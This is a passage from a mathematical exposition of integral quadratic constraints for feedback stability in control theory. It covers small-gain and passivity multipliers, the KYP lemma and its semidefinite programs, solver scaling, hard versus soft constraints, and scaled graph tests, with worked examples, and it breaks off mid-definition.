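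Stability can also fail without the margin $\varepsilon$, as Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024) show with the arctangent in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*. Since $|\arctan v| < |v|$ for every nonzero $v$, the arctangent reduces the signal on each pass around the loop $v = \arctan v + f$. Near zero, however, $v - \arctan v \approx v^3/3$, so a disturbance of 0.001 produces $v \approx 0.145$. Smaller disturbances are amplified even more, so no finite constant $c$ bounds the ratio of the response to the disturbance.

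### Small gain and passivity

The classical theorems follow from particular choices of $\Pi$. If $\Delta$ has gain at most $\gamma$, it satisfies the IQC defined by

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} \gamma^2 I & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{bmatrix}.$$

Condition 3 becomes $\gamma^2 G^*G - I \le -\varepsilon I$, so the gain of $G$ must stay below $1/\gamma$. This is the small-gain theorem.

Call $\Delta$ passive if $\int v^\top u\,dt \ge 0$ for all its finite-energy inputs $v$ and outputs $u$. If $v$ is a velocity and $u$ the opposing force, a passive component never returns more energy than it has absorbed. The obvious multiplier has zeros on the diagonal and $I$ off it, and condition 3 would then require $G + G^* \le -\varepsilon I$. Few physical models can meet this, because their response fades to zero at high frequency and takes the margin with it. Megretski and Rantzer add two small terms:

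$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} \varepsilon I & I \\ I & -\varepsilon I/\|\Delta\|^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A passive $\Delta$ still satisfies this IQC, because $\|u\| \le \|\Delta\|\,\|v\|$. Condition 3 now holds whenever $G + G^* \le -\varepsilon\, G^*G$, and both sides can approach zero together.

For $G(s) = -k/(s+1)$, the inequality holds for every $k > 0$ with $\varepsilon = 2/k$, so the loop is stable with any passive $\Delta$ of finite gain. The small-gain theorem covers only $k\|\Delta\| < 1$, because its condition does not depend on the sign of $G$.

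### Adding constraints

Suppose that every $\tau\Delta$ satisfies several IQCs, defined by $\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_n$. It also satisfies the one defined by

$$\Pi = x_1\Pi_1 + \dots + x_n\Pi_n, \qquad x_1,\dots,x_n \ge 0,$$

since a sum of nonnegative numbers with nonnegative weights is nonnegative. The loop is stable if any choice of weights makes $\Pi$ meet condition 3. Replacing a list of inequalities with one weighted sum is known as the S-procedure. A negative weight would reverse the inequality it multiplies, and nothing is known about the reversed inequality. A new constraint can never destroy an existing certificate, because the solver can give it weight zero.

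Constraints that prove little separately can prove much more together. Let $G(s) = -k/(s+1)^2$, and suppose that $\Delta$ is passive and has gain at most 1. The small-gain theorem certifies $k < 1$. Passivity alone certifies nothing, because the real part of $G(j\omega)$ is positive for $\omega > 1$. Now give the gain constraint weight 1 and the passivity constraint weight $2/k$:

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2/k \\ 2/k & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

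Substituting $G$ and multiplying by $(1+\omega^2)^2$ turns the strict form of condition 3 into

$$(\omega^2-1)^2 + 4 - k^2 > 0 ,$$

which holds at every frequency when $k < 2$. Passivity rules out the dangerous behavior at low frequencies, where the amplification exceeds 1, and the gain bound takes over at high frequencies, where the phase is unfavorable.

No pair of weights works for $k \ge 2$. Megretski and Rantzer's result on failed searches then implies that some passive component with gain at most 1 destabilizes the loop. Extending the certified range would require another fact about $\Delta$.

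### Multipliers that use the future

Earlier stability proofs also used multipliers. They followed Zames in allowing signals with infinite energy, so their inequalities had to hold over every finite interval from 0 to $T$. This was a problem for noncausal multipliers, which relate a signal's present value to its later values. These multipliers appear only in the proof, so no physical device has to compute them, but an inequality that depends on what happens after $T$ can fail when the signal is cut off at $T$.

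The older remedy was to factor the multiplier $M(j\omega)$ as $M = M_-M_+$, where $M_+$, its inverse, and the conjugate transposes of $M_-$ and of its inverse are all stable and causal. Engineers could then move each factor into a different half of the loop. Megretski and Rantzer write that this requirement was usually not a serious problem for systems with one input and one output, but that the known conditions for systems with several inputs and outputs were "far too restrictive". Khong, Chen and Lanzon, in *Feedback Stability Analysis via Dissipativity with Dynamic Supply Rates*, similarly criticize methods that require stable and stably invertible multipliers.

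The 1997 theorem does not need the factors. Putting $M$ in place of $I$ in the passivity multiplier leaves two requirements besides well-posedness:

$$\mathrm{Re}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \hat v^* M\, \widehat{\Delta(v)}\, d\omega \ge 0, \qquad M^*G + G^*M \le -\varepsilon\, G^*G .$$

The proof does not need the factors because it applies the constraint only in step 1, to signals of finite energy over infinite time. Step 2 extends the result to finite intervals by using the stability already established at a smaller $\tau$. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Packard and Balas) highlights that the theorem bounds the gain over every finite horizon even though its constraints generally hold only over an infinite one. That paper and *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (Scherer and Veenman, 2018) connect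 the theorem to proofs based on stored energy.

Without the factorization, the theorem requires the loop to be well-posed for every $\tau$, not just for $\tau = 1$. Megretski and Rantzer call this assumption "very mild". It remains in use, for instance in *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems via IQCs and the Generalized KYP* (2026).

### Weaker assumptions

The second report by Megretski and Rantzer replaces the scaling of $\Delta$ by $\tau$ with a more general path, in which both $G$ and $\Delta$ can change with $\tau$, starting from any loop already known to be stable. The path must be continuous in the gap, a measure of distance between systems. Two systems are close in the gap if every input-output pair of one is near some pair of the other, relative to the size of the first pair. The report also covers components with several possible outputs for the same input, such as relays and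 dry friction, so solutions must exist but need not be unique.

Megretski (1997), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Rate Limiters*, needed a different path for a saturation-like function $\varphi$ that feeds an integrator, because some of his constraints have the wrong sign in $\Pi_{22}$ for scaling by $\tau$ to work. He used $\tau\varphi(z) + (1-\tau)Kz$, where $K$ is the slope of $\varphi$ at zero. This blend satisfies the same constraints for every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and it is linear at $\tau = 0$. Megretski did not know whether the path is continuous in the usual sense at $\tau = 1$, so he proved the theorem under a weaker condition. He showed that the stable values of $\tau$ form a closed set and that stability at any $\tau < 1$ implies stability at slightly larger values, so the largest stable value must be 1.

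The classical theorem also requires $G$ and $\Delta$ to have finite gain. An integrator has infinite gain, since a short pulse at its input leaves a constant nonzero output. Megretski and Rantzer handle such a component by enclosing it in an inner feedback loop that has finite gain. The alternative is to use hard constraints, which hold over every finite interval. The theorem for hard constraints needs no path and allows components of infinite gain. Soft constraints are guaranteed only over infinite time. In *On Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Khong (2022) used their theory, with paths continuous in the gap, to derive the theorem for hard constraints. In the other direction, Khong and Lanzon showed in *Connections between integral quadratic constraints and dissipativity* that the classical theorem follows from the one for hard constraints, at least when the entries of $\Pi$ are ratios of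 polynomials. For discrete-time loops, Su, Zhao and Khong (2022) gave conditions for exponential convergence in *On the exponential convergence of input-output signals* that allow both components to have infinite gain.

Khong and Lanzon also removed the requirement that one part of the loop be linear. They stack two nonlinear components $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ into a single $\Delta$ and let $G$ be the constant matrix $H$ that swaps their signals. If the components satisfy IQCs defined by $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ along the whole path, condition 3 becomes

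$$H^\top \Pi_1 H + \alpha\,\Pi_2 < 0 \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0,$$

at every frequency, including the limit as $\omega \to \infty$. For two gain bounds $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, this requires $\gamma_1^2 < \alpha < 1/\gamma_2^2$. Such an $\alpha$ exists exactly when $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$, which is the small-gain theorem for two nonlinear components.

Chaffey and colleagues prove well-posedness instead of assuming it. They apply the constraint to the difference between two trajectories and require $G$ and $\Delta$ to have finite incremental gain, meaning that the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. Each small increase in $\tau$ then makes the loop equation a contraction, a map that brings any two signals closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one solution of finite energy. The proof does not use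 signals of infinite energy. Finite incremental gain is a stronger assumption, however, and it excludes functions such as $v\sin^2 v$, whose slope is unbounded and which produced three solutions above.

Their theorem also justifies a graphical test based on the scaled relative graph, a region of the complex plane. For each pair of inputs to a component, the graph records how much the component amplifies their difference, and the angle between the input and output differences. The loop is stable if the regions for the two components, suitably transformed, stay at least a fixed distance apart for every $\tau$. *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) removes the path from this test by defining the regions over finite intervals, which also allows one component to be an integrator. *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026)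 keeps the path but measures its continuity with an incremental version of the gap, so that one component can have infinite gain. The loop must still be well-defined at every point along the path.

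## Turning the frequency condition into a semidefinite program

Condition 3 of the stability theorem is an inequality at every frequency, so it amounts to infinitely many inequalities. A computer could test them on a grid, but a lightly damped system can break the limit between two grid points. Take

$$G(s) = \frac{0.003\,s}{s^2 + 0.002\,s + 1}.$$

Its amplification is 1.5 at $\omega = 1$ but exceeds 1 only between about $\omega = 0.9989$ and $1.0011$. At the grid points 0.995 and 1.005 it is below 0.3, so a small-gain test on that grid would pass components that can destabilize the loop.

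The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma replaces the inequalities at all frequencies with a single matrix inequality. Balakrishnan (2003) stresses in *Fast Algorithms for SDPs derived from the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma* that this replacement is exact and involves no frequency sampling.

### The lemma and why it holds

Let $A$ and $B$ come from the state-space form, with $n$ states and $m$ inputs, and let $M$ be a real symmetric matrix with $n+m$ rows. Assume that $A$ has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. Then

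$$\begin{bmatrix} (j\omega I - A)^{-1}B \\ I \end{bmatrix}^{*} M \begin{bmatrix} (j\omega I - A)^{-1}B \\ I \end{bmatrix} < 0 \quad \text{for all } \omega, \text{ including } \omega \to \infty,$$

holds exactly when some real symmetric matrix $P$ satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB \\ B^\top P & 0 \end{bmatrix} + M < 0 .$$

*On the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma* (Rantzer, 1996) is the standard modern reference. For a constant multiplier $\Pi$, substituting $v = Cx + Du$ into the constraint gives $M$, and the frequency inequality is then condition 3.

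To get from the matrix inequality to the frequency inequality, write the former as

$$2\,\mathrm{Re}\; x^*P(Ax+Bu) + \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^{*} M \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix} < 0$$

for every nonzero complex pair $(x,u)$. Pick a frequency $\omega$ and a vector $u$, and set $x = (j\omega I - A)^{-1}Bu$. Then $Ax + Bu = j\omega x$, and the first term becomes $2\,\mathrm{Re}(j\omega\, x^*Px)$. This is zero because $x^*Px$ is real, so only the frequency inequality remains. In the time domain, a system in steady oscillation returns to the same state after each period, so $x^\top P x$ has no net change.

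The converse follows from convexity. Suppose no $P$ works. The matrices on the left side of the matrix inequality, taken over all $P$, then form a flat set that does not meet the convex set of negative definite matrices, so a hyperplane separates the two sets. In matrix terms, there is a nonzero positive semidefinite $Z$ with

$$(AZ_{11} + BZ_{21}) + (AZ_{11} + BZ_{21})^\top = 0, \qquad \mathrm{trace}(MZ) \ge 0 .$$

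The equation on the left lets us write $Z$ as a finite sum of terms $z_k z_k^*$, where each $z_k = (x_k,u_k)$ either satisfies $Ax_k + Bu_k = j\omega_k x_k$ for some real $\omega_k$ or has $x_k = 0$, which corresponds to infinite frequency. Since $\mathrm{trace}(MZ)$ is the sum of the $z_k^* M z_k$, at least one of them is nonnegative, and the frequency inequality fails at the corresponding frequency. If the inequality holds at every frequency, a suitable $P$ must therefore exist. Willems proved the lemma using optimal control, and his proof may be the simplest, according to *A frequency-domain analysis of inexact gradient methods* (2019).

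Scholl points out that IQC analysis needs only the easier direction of the lemma, because the frequency inequality follows once a solver has found $P$. The harder direction guarantees that a suitable $P$ exists whenever the inequality holds, so searching for $P$ adds no conservatism. Proofs that start from a Lyapunov function use the harder direction to show from a frequency plot that such a $P$ exists.

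With $\le$ in place of $<$, the usual statement also assumes that $(A,B)$ is controllable, meaning that the input can steer the state anywhere. Some such assumption is necessary. For $A = -1$, $B = 0$ and $M$ with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, the frequency expression is zero everywhere, which satisfies the weak inequality. The matrix in the lemma is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -2p & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

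which is not negative semidefinite for any $p$. Scholl uses a version that replaces controllability with two weaker assumptions: the inequality is strict at one frequency or more, and every mode that the input cannot influence lies off the imaginary axis.

### The one-state loop again

For the loop $\dot x = -x + u$ with $|u| \le \gamma|x|$, the frequency condition is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\omega^2} - 1 < 0 .$$

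The frequency condition is hardest to meet at $\omega = 0$, where it requires $\gamma < 1$. The lemma turns this condition into the matrix inequality already derived for this loop. That inequality amounts to $(p-1)^2 < 1 - \gamma^2$, which has a solution $p$ exactly when $\gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.6$, every $p$ between 0.2 and 1.8 works. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the interval shrinks to $p = 1$.

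The ends of the interval, $p = 1 \pm \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, solve $p^2 - 2p + \gamma^2 = 0$. This is the one-state case of an algebraic Riccati equation, a quadratic matrix equation that has fast solvers. *A structure exploiting SDP solver for robust controller synthesis* (Gramlich, Holicki and colleagues, 2023) uses the corresponding fact for larger systems, which is that when $(A,B)$ is controllable, the matrix inequality has a solution exactly when $M$'s lower right block is negative definite and the Riccati equation has a suitable solution.

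### Searching for the multiplier and P together

Most components satisfy infinitely many IQCs, and nobody knows in advance which one will prove stability. Megretski and Rantzer therefore choose a list of valid multipliers $\Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_r$, called basis functions, and form their weighted sum, with the nonnegative weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ still to be determined.

A multiplier that varies with frequency also fits the lemma. Write it as $\Pi_q = \Psi^*K_q\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a stable filter acting on $(v,u)$ and $K_q$ is a constant symmetric matrix. Adding the filter's states to those of $G$ gives a larger system with new matrices $A, B, C, D$, whose output is the filter's output. With $M_q = [\,C\;\;D\,]^\top K_q\,[\,C\;\;D\,]$, condition 3 becomes

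$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA & PB \\ B^\top P & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \lambda_1 M_1 + \dots + \lambda_r M_r < 0 .$$

No unknown multiplies another here, so the search for $P$ and the weights is a single convex program. The user has to fix the filter's poles beforehand, because they enter $A$, which multiplies $P$.

The loop that needed both a gain bound and passivity shows how this works. There $G(s) = -k/(s+1)^2$, and the combined constraints certified every $k < 2$. With $x_2 = \dot x_1$, its state equations are $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1 - 2x_2 + u$, with $v = -kx_1$. The unknowns are two weights and the three different entries of $P$. For $k = 1.5$, weight 1 on the gain constraint and $4/3$ on passivity work with

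$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 6 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{giving} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} -0.75 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 1 & -5 & 2 \\ -0.5 & 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix} < 0 .$$

Anyone can check this certificate by computing three determinants. For $k \ge 2$, the frequency condition has no solution, so by the lemma no choice of the five numbers works.

### Cost in the number of states

With $r$ weights and $n$ states, counting those of the filter, the program has $r + n(n+1)/2$ unknowns. At 100 states, $P$ alone contributes 5050 of them. General-purpose interior-point solvers, the usual type for SDPs, solve a dense linear system in all the unknowns at each step, so the work per step grows like $n^6$. Doubling the number of states multiplies that work by 64. Memory grows like $n^4$, and at 500 states the coefficients of the linear system would fill about 125 gigabytes.

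Specialized solvers exploit the way $P$ enters the inequality. Balakrishnan reported methods that need on the order of $n^4$ or $n^3$ operations per step. For a problem with 100 states, the $n^4$ method took 3.3 seconds per step on a 2003 desktop computer, while the general solver SeDuMi took 325 seconds. Gramlich and colleagues remove $P$ from the search. For each trial set of weights, they compute the largest and smallest solutions of the Riccati equation, and they keep the search away from weights for which the two solutions merge. In the one-state loop, the gap between the two solutions is $2\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which shrinks to zero at $\gamma = 1$.

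They timed their solver on controller design problems, which contain the same kind of matrix inequality and also require $P$ to be positive definite. For a model of a mass on a cable, with one weight, the total times were:

| States | General solver (Mosek) | Gramlich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.5 s | 0.90 s |
| 120 | 234 s | 2.59 s |
| 240 | 2095 s | 19.9 s |
| 480 | over 10,000 s | 92.0 s |
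| 960 | over 10,000 s | 404 s |

Mosek's times grew by less than the factor of 64 per doubling, but it failed at 480 states. The specialized solver also handled a heat-flow model with 4489 states in under two and a half hours. The method suits these problems because they had only one or two weights, and the number of matrix equations it solves at each step grows with the square of the number of weights.

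The frequency condition takes much less computation to check for positive systems. *On the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma for Positive Systems* (Rantzer, 2012) extended earlier results showing that $P$ can be diagonal, which leaves $n$ unknowns instead of $n(n+1)/2$. A later paper with the same title (Rantzer, 2016) replaced the semidefinite program with a linear program.

### Coefficients that vary within a polytope

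Before IQCs, engineers often proved stability by looking for one quadratic Lyapunov function that works for every possible value of the uncertain coefficients. Consider

$$\dot x = (A + B\Delta(t)C)x ,$$

where $A$ is stable and the matrix $\Delta(t)$ can move arbitrarily fast within a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of given corner matrices $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_N$. Assume that the polytope contains zero. The system is quadratically stable if a single $P$ satisfies

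$$P(A + B\Delta_iC) + (A + B\Delta_iC)^\top P < 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N .$$

The left side is affine in $\Delta_i$, so the inequality also holds everywhere between the corners, and $V = x^\top P x$ decreases however $\Delta$ varies.

The IQC approach uses a constant multiplier with blocks $\Pi_{11}$, $\Pi_{12}$ and $\Pi_{22}$. It requires

$$\Pi_{11} + \Pi_{12}\Delta_i + \Delta_i^\top\Pi_{12}^\top + \Delta_i^\top\Pi_{22}\Delta_i > 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

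together with the matrix inequality of the KYP lemma. That inequality forces $\Pi_{22}$ to be negative definite, so checking the corners is again enough.

Megretski and Rantzer proved in 1995 that a given $P$ passes the quadratic stability test exactly when it passes the IQC test with some constant multiplier. One direction follows by substituting $u = \Delta_iCx$ into the matrix inequality. The multiplier then contributes a nonnegative term, so the rest must be negative, and the rest is the quadratic stability condition. For the other direction, they build the multiplier from $P$. For each pair $(y,u)$ they define

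$$\sigma(y,u) = \min_{Cx = y}\left[-\varepsilon\left(|x|^2 + |u|^2\right) - 2x^\top P(Ax+Bu)\right]$$

with a small $\varepsilon > 0$. This is a quadratic form, and its matrix is the required multiplier. The matrix inequality holds by construction, and quadratic stability makes $\sigma(y,\Delta_iy)$ positive at every corner.

The tests are equally powerful but differ in size. If $\Delta$ has $l$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the quadratic stability inequalities have $Nn$ rows, while the IQC test has $n + m + Nl$. For a system with 50 states and three independently varying coefficients, which give eight corners, the IQC test has 77 rows instead of 400, while the number of unknowns rises only from 1275 to 1296. The number of corners still doubles with each additional coefficient. Both tests can also reject stable systems, and Megretski and Rantzer knew of no efficient general condition that is both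 necessary and sufficient. With frequency-dependent multipliers, the quadratic function also depends on the filter's states and need not be positive, so its interpretation as stored energy changes.

### Limited frequency bands

Sometimes an inequality has to hold only in part of the frequency range. In 2005 T. Iwasaki and S. Hara published a generalized KYP lemma for this case, which adds a second unknown matrix $Q \ge 0$. If $(A,B)$ is controllable, the weak frequency inequality holds for all $\omega \ge \varpi$ (except at eigenvalues of $A$ on the imaginary axis) exactly when some symmetric $P$ and $Q \ge 0$ satisfy

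$$M + \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ I & 0 \end{bmatrix}^{\top} \begin{bmatrix} Q & P \\ P & -\varpi^2Q \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ I & 0 \end{bmatrix} \le 0 .$$

At frequency $\omega$, the terms with $P$ cancel as before and those with $Q$ add up to $(\omega^2 - \varpi^2)\,x^*Qx$. This sum is nonnegative inside the band, so the expression with $M$ must be at most zero there. Below $\varpi$ the sum is at most zero, so the expression with $M$ can be positive. Reversing the signs of both $Q$ blocks gives the version for $0 \le \omega \le \varpi$.

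For $G(s) = 1/(s+1)$, the maximum gain over all frequencies is 1. To bound the gain by $\gamma$ at frequencies above $\varpi$, let $M$ have diagonal entries 1 and $-\gamma^2$. With $P = Q = 1/(1+\varpi^2)$, the inequality holds for $\gamma^2 = 1/(1+\varpi^2)$, which equals $|G(j\varpi)|^2$. At $\varpi = 3$, the certified gain is about 0.32.

*Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems via IQCs* (Krebbekx, Tóth and Das, November 2026) uses the generalized lemma to extend Bode diagrams to nonlinear systems. A Bode diagram plots a linear system's amplification and phase shift against frequency. In a nonlinear loop, the amplification also depends on the size of the input, and a sine wave can produce outputs at other frequencies. The paper plots an upper bound, valid for all input sizes, on the ratio of the output's root mean square to the input's. It does this for pure sine waves, for periodic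 inputs that include higher harmonics, and for periodic inputs with no content above a given frequency. The plots contain no phase, and the method assumes that every periodic input eventually produces an output with the same period.

A sine-wave external input of frequency $\omega_0$ has content only at $\omega_0$, but the nonlinearity can send signals around the loop at zero frequency and at every multiple of $\omega_0$. The program therefore imposes the full inequality at $\omega_0$ and a weaker one, with the external input set to zero, at the other frequencies. To cover the multiples, it imposes the weaker inequality on the whole band above $2\omega_0$, which may make the bound larger than necessary. The solver minimizes the bound, and repeating this for many values of $\omega_0$ gives the curve.

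Their test case was a motor-driven disk with an off-center weight, so that gravity adds a torque proportional to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the disk's angle. They computed bounds at 100 frequencies for two controllers. One controller included an integrator, which should drive the tracking error toward zero for slow reference signals. The computed bounds did not show this when they used only the sector bound on the sine function, because the sector bound also allows time-varying gains that can destroy the effect. They then added Zames–Falb multipliers, which use the sine function's oddness, time invariance and limited slope. Ten filters of the form $(p/(s+p))^k$, with $p$ between 0.01 and 100 and $k$ equal to 1 or 2, gave 41 multipliers and 30 filter states. The bound at low frequencies then closely matched the linearized system, but the overall weighted gain bound did not improve.

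In simulations with sine waves of four amplitudes, every measured ratio stayed below the bound, and at each tested frequency at least one amplitude came close to it. On the real disk, the ratios exceeded the bound at the smallest amplitude and the four lowest frequencies. Static friction, which the model leaves out, held the disk still for most of those runs. The model also omits the motor's 10-volt limit, and the researchers computed no ratio for runs that exceeded it. In a separate test with a ramped reference and added noise, the controller with the integrator commanded more than 10 volts, and the disk's motion differed greatly from the simulation.

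## Constraints that hold at every moment and constraints that hold only in total

A gain bound limits total energy but not the state at a particular time, so it does not show that an aircraft's angle of attack will stay in range for the next two seconds. Proving that requires an inequality that holds up to each time $T$, but some IQCs hold only when integrated over all time.

### The same constraint written in time

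Factor the multiplier as $\Pi = \Psi^* M \Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a stable filter and $M$ a constant symmetric matrix. The filter starts at rest and takes in the signals of $\Delta$:

$$\dot\xi = A_\Psi \xi + B_\Psi \begin{bmatrix} v \\ u \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z = C_\Psi \xi + D_\Psi \begin{bmatrix} v \\ u \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \xi(0) = 0 .$$

Parseval's theorem, which equates energy computed over time with energy computed over frequency, then gives

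$$\sigma(v,u) = \int_0^\infty z^\top M z \, dt .$$

The constraint is hard if $\int_0^T z^\top M z\,dt \ge 0$ for every $T$ and every input $v$, including inputs of infinite energy. It is soft if the integral is guaranteed to be nonnegative only over infinite time and for inputs of finite energy.

Popov's criterion contains a term that can be of either kind. Let $u = \varphi(v)$ with $\varphi$ in the sector $[0,\beta]$, let $v(0) = 0$, and let $q$ be any real number. Then

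$$\int_0^T q\,\dot v\,\varphi(v)\,dt = q\int_0^{v(T)} \varphi(s)\,ds .$$

The integral on the right is the area under the graph of $\varphi$ between 0 and $v(T)$, which is never negative because $\varphi(s)$ has the same sign as $s$. The constraint is therefore hard for positive $q$. For negative $q$, the constraint's integral up to $T$ can be negative. But if $v$ and $\dot v$ have finite energy, $v(T)$ tends to zero, so the integral over all time is zero for either sign of $q$ and the constraint still holds as a soft one. For example, with saturation and $q = -1$, the constraint's integral for a signal that rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 is $-0.5$ at the signal's peak and 0 at the end.

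### One multiplier with both labels

Seiler and colleagues pointed out that whether a constraint is hard depends on the factorization $(\Psi, M)$, not on $\Pi$ alone. For example, suppose $\Delta$ has one input, one output and gain at most 1, so that $\Pi$ has diagonal entries $1$ and $-1$. With no filter, the constraint up to time $T$ is $\int_0^T (v^2 - u^2)\,dt \ge 0$, which every such causal $\Delta$ satisfies.

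Now pass $v$ through the filter $(s-1)/(s+1)$, which shifts the phase of a sine wave but leaves its amplitude unchanged. The product $\Psi^*M\Psi$ is the same $\Pi$ as before. In the time domain, $\dot\xi = -\xi + v$, $z_1 = v - 2\xi$ and $z_2 = u$, and a short calculation gives

$$\int_0^T (z_1^2 - z_2^2)\,dt = \int_0^T (v^2 - u^2)\,dt - 2\,\xi(T)^2 .$$

For $\Delta(v) = v$ the first integral on the right is zero, so the left side is negative whenever $\xi(T) \ne 0$, that is, whenever the filter still holds some of the signal at time $T$. The constraint is therefore soft with this factorization.

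### The proof by stored energy

With a hard constraint, stability follows from a dissipation inequality. Set $e = 0$, so that the loop is $v = Gu + f$ and $u = \Delta(v)$, and combine the states of $G$ and the filter into an extended state $\eta = (x, \xi)$. The KYP lemma turns condition 3 into a matrix inequality with an unknown symmetric matrix $P$. Since this inequality is strict, it leaves room for two more terms. For some $\gamma > 0$,

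$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\eta^\top P\eta + z^\top M z + \frac{1}{\gamma}|v|^2 - \gamma |f|^2 \le 0$$

for every $f$ and $u$. Here $\eta^\top P \eta$ is the storage function. Integrating from rest gives

$$\eta(T)^\top P\,\eta(T) + \int_0^T z^\top M z\,dt + \frac{1}{\gamma}\int_0^T |v|^2 dt \le \gamma \int_0^T |f|^2 dt .$$

If the constraint is hard and $P$ is positive semidefinite, the first two terms are nonnegative, and dropping them leaves $\|v\|_T \le \gamma \|f\|_T$ for every $T$. The proof never scales $\Delta$ by $\tau$, so we don't have to assume that the IQC or well-posedness holds for weaker versions of the feedback.

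A soft constraint does not justify dropping the integral of $z^\top Mz$ at finite $T$. If $v$ were known to have finite energy, we could let $T$ go to infinity. The extended state would then tend to zero, the soft constraint would apply, and the same bound would follow. But the proof cannot assume that $v$ has finite energy, because that is what it has to establish.

The sign of $P$ matters too. Recall the loop with $G(s) = 2/(s+1)$, $\Delta(v) = v$ and $\sigma(v,u) = 0.2\|v\|^2 - \|v-u\|^2$, whose state grows exponentially. Its constraint is hard, because the integral up to $T$ is $0.2\int_0^T v^2\,dt$. The matrix inequality is

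$$\begin{bmatrix} -2p - 3.2 & p+2 \\ p+2 & -1 \end{bmatrix} < 0 ,$$

and its solutions $p$ lie between about $-1.45$ and $-0.55$. With $p = -1$ the storage function is $-x^2$, which can fall forever while $x$ grows.

### Changing the signal after time T

A soft constraint is also hard if $\Pi$ is constant and its block $\Pi_{22}$, which acts on $u$, is negative semidefinite. Setting any input $v$ to zero after time $T$ does not change the output of $\Delta$ up to $T$, because $\Delta$ is causal. After $T$, the integrand is just $u^\top \Pi_{22}u \le 0$. The total integral is nonnegative and the part after $T$ is at most zero, so the part up to $T$ must be nonnegative.

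A filter complicates this argument because it has memory. It keeps ringing after $v$ stops, and the ringing can make $z^\top Mz$ positive. Seiler and colleagues instead choose an input after $T$ that silences the positive part. They assume that for some $\varepsilon > 0$, $\Pi_{11} \ge \varepsilon I$ and $\Pi_{22} \le -\varepsilon I$ at every frequency. A rational multiplier with these signs has a factorization

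$$M = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Psi = \begin{bmatrix} \Psi_{11} & 0 \\ \Psi_{21} & \Psi_{22} \end{bmatrix},$$

in which $\Psi_{11}$ has a stable inverse. Any $v$ on the interval up to $T$ then has a finite-energy continuation that keeps $z_1 = \Psi_{11}v$ at zero from $T$ onwards. After $T$ the integrand is $-|z_2|^2$, and the rest of the argument is as before.

According to Seiler and colleagues, all constraints in Megretski and Rantzer's list meet the sign conditions with $\varepsilon = 0$, except some for sector bounds and for coefficients in a polytope. For example, a sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ with $\alpha > 0$ fails them because $\Pi_{11} = -2\alpha\beta < 0$. Where the conditions hold only with $\varepsilon = 0$, a small change to the multiplier makes them strict. The Popov constraint, Megretski and Rantzer's standard example of a soft constraint, is therefore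 arbitrarily close to one with a hard factorization.

The dissipation proof also needs a positive $P$. In 2015 Peter Seiler obtained both a hard constraint and a positive $P$ from a J-spectral factorization, in which $M$ has the same form as above and the whole filter $\Psi$ is square and has a stable inverse. As Scherer and Veenman describe the result, it requires $\Pi_{11} > 0$ and $\Pi_{22} \le 0$ at every frequency, and it guarantees that the solutions $P$ of the matrix inequality are positive definite. The result also covers multipliers that relate a signal to its own future, because the filter $\Psi$ is causal even when the multiplier is not, so the proof uses only the past. The drawback is that finding the factorization means solving a Riccati equation that depends on $\Pi$ while the solver is still searching for $\Pi$.

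### Soft and hard scaled graphs

Graphical stability tests have recently used the argument for constant multipliers. A scaled graph is like a scaled relative graph but uses single inputs instead of differences between two inputs. A soft scaled graph uses complete signals of finite energy, and a hard one uses signals cut off at every time $T$. Hard graphs allow a simpler stability test that doesn't require a path from zero to full feedback, but computing a region that contains a hard graph normally adds the requirement $P \ge 0$ to the semidefinite program.

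Baron-Prada, Krebbekx and colleagues (2026), in *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability*, remove that requirement for some disks. A disk with center $c$ on the real axis and radius $r$ corresponds to the multiplier

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} r^2 - c^2 & c \\ c & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has the required signs exactly when $r > |c|$, that is, when zero lies inside the disk. For a stable causal system, such a disk contains the soft graph exactly when it contains the hard one. An engineer can therefore compute the disk with $P$ unrestricted and still apply the simpler test.

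In one example with two linear systems, the disks had centers 0.1 and 0.52 and radii 0.78 and 0.75. After the inversion and reflection that the test prescribes, the regions were 0.2 apart, so the feedback loop was stable. Leaving $P$ unrestricted cut computing time by 15 to 44% on systems with 10 to 300 states, all built from decoupled first-order parts. Baron-Prada and colleagues also fitted ellipses, which covered 21% and 9% less area than the disks for the same two systems. They proved containment in ellipses only for soft graphs, so the simpler test does not yet apply to ellipses.

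### Terminal costs

Scherer and Veenman keep the original factorization and account for what the filter still holds at time $T$. In their definition, $\Delta$ satisfies a finite-horizon constraint with terminal cost matrix $Z$ if

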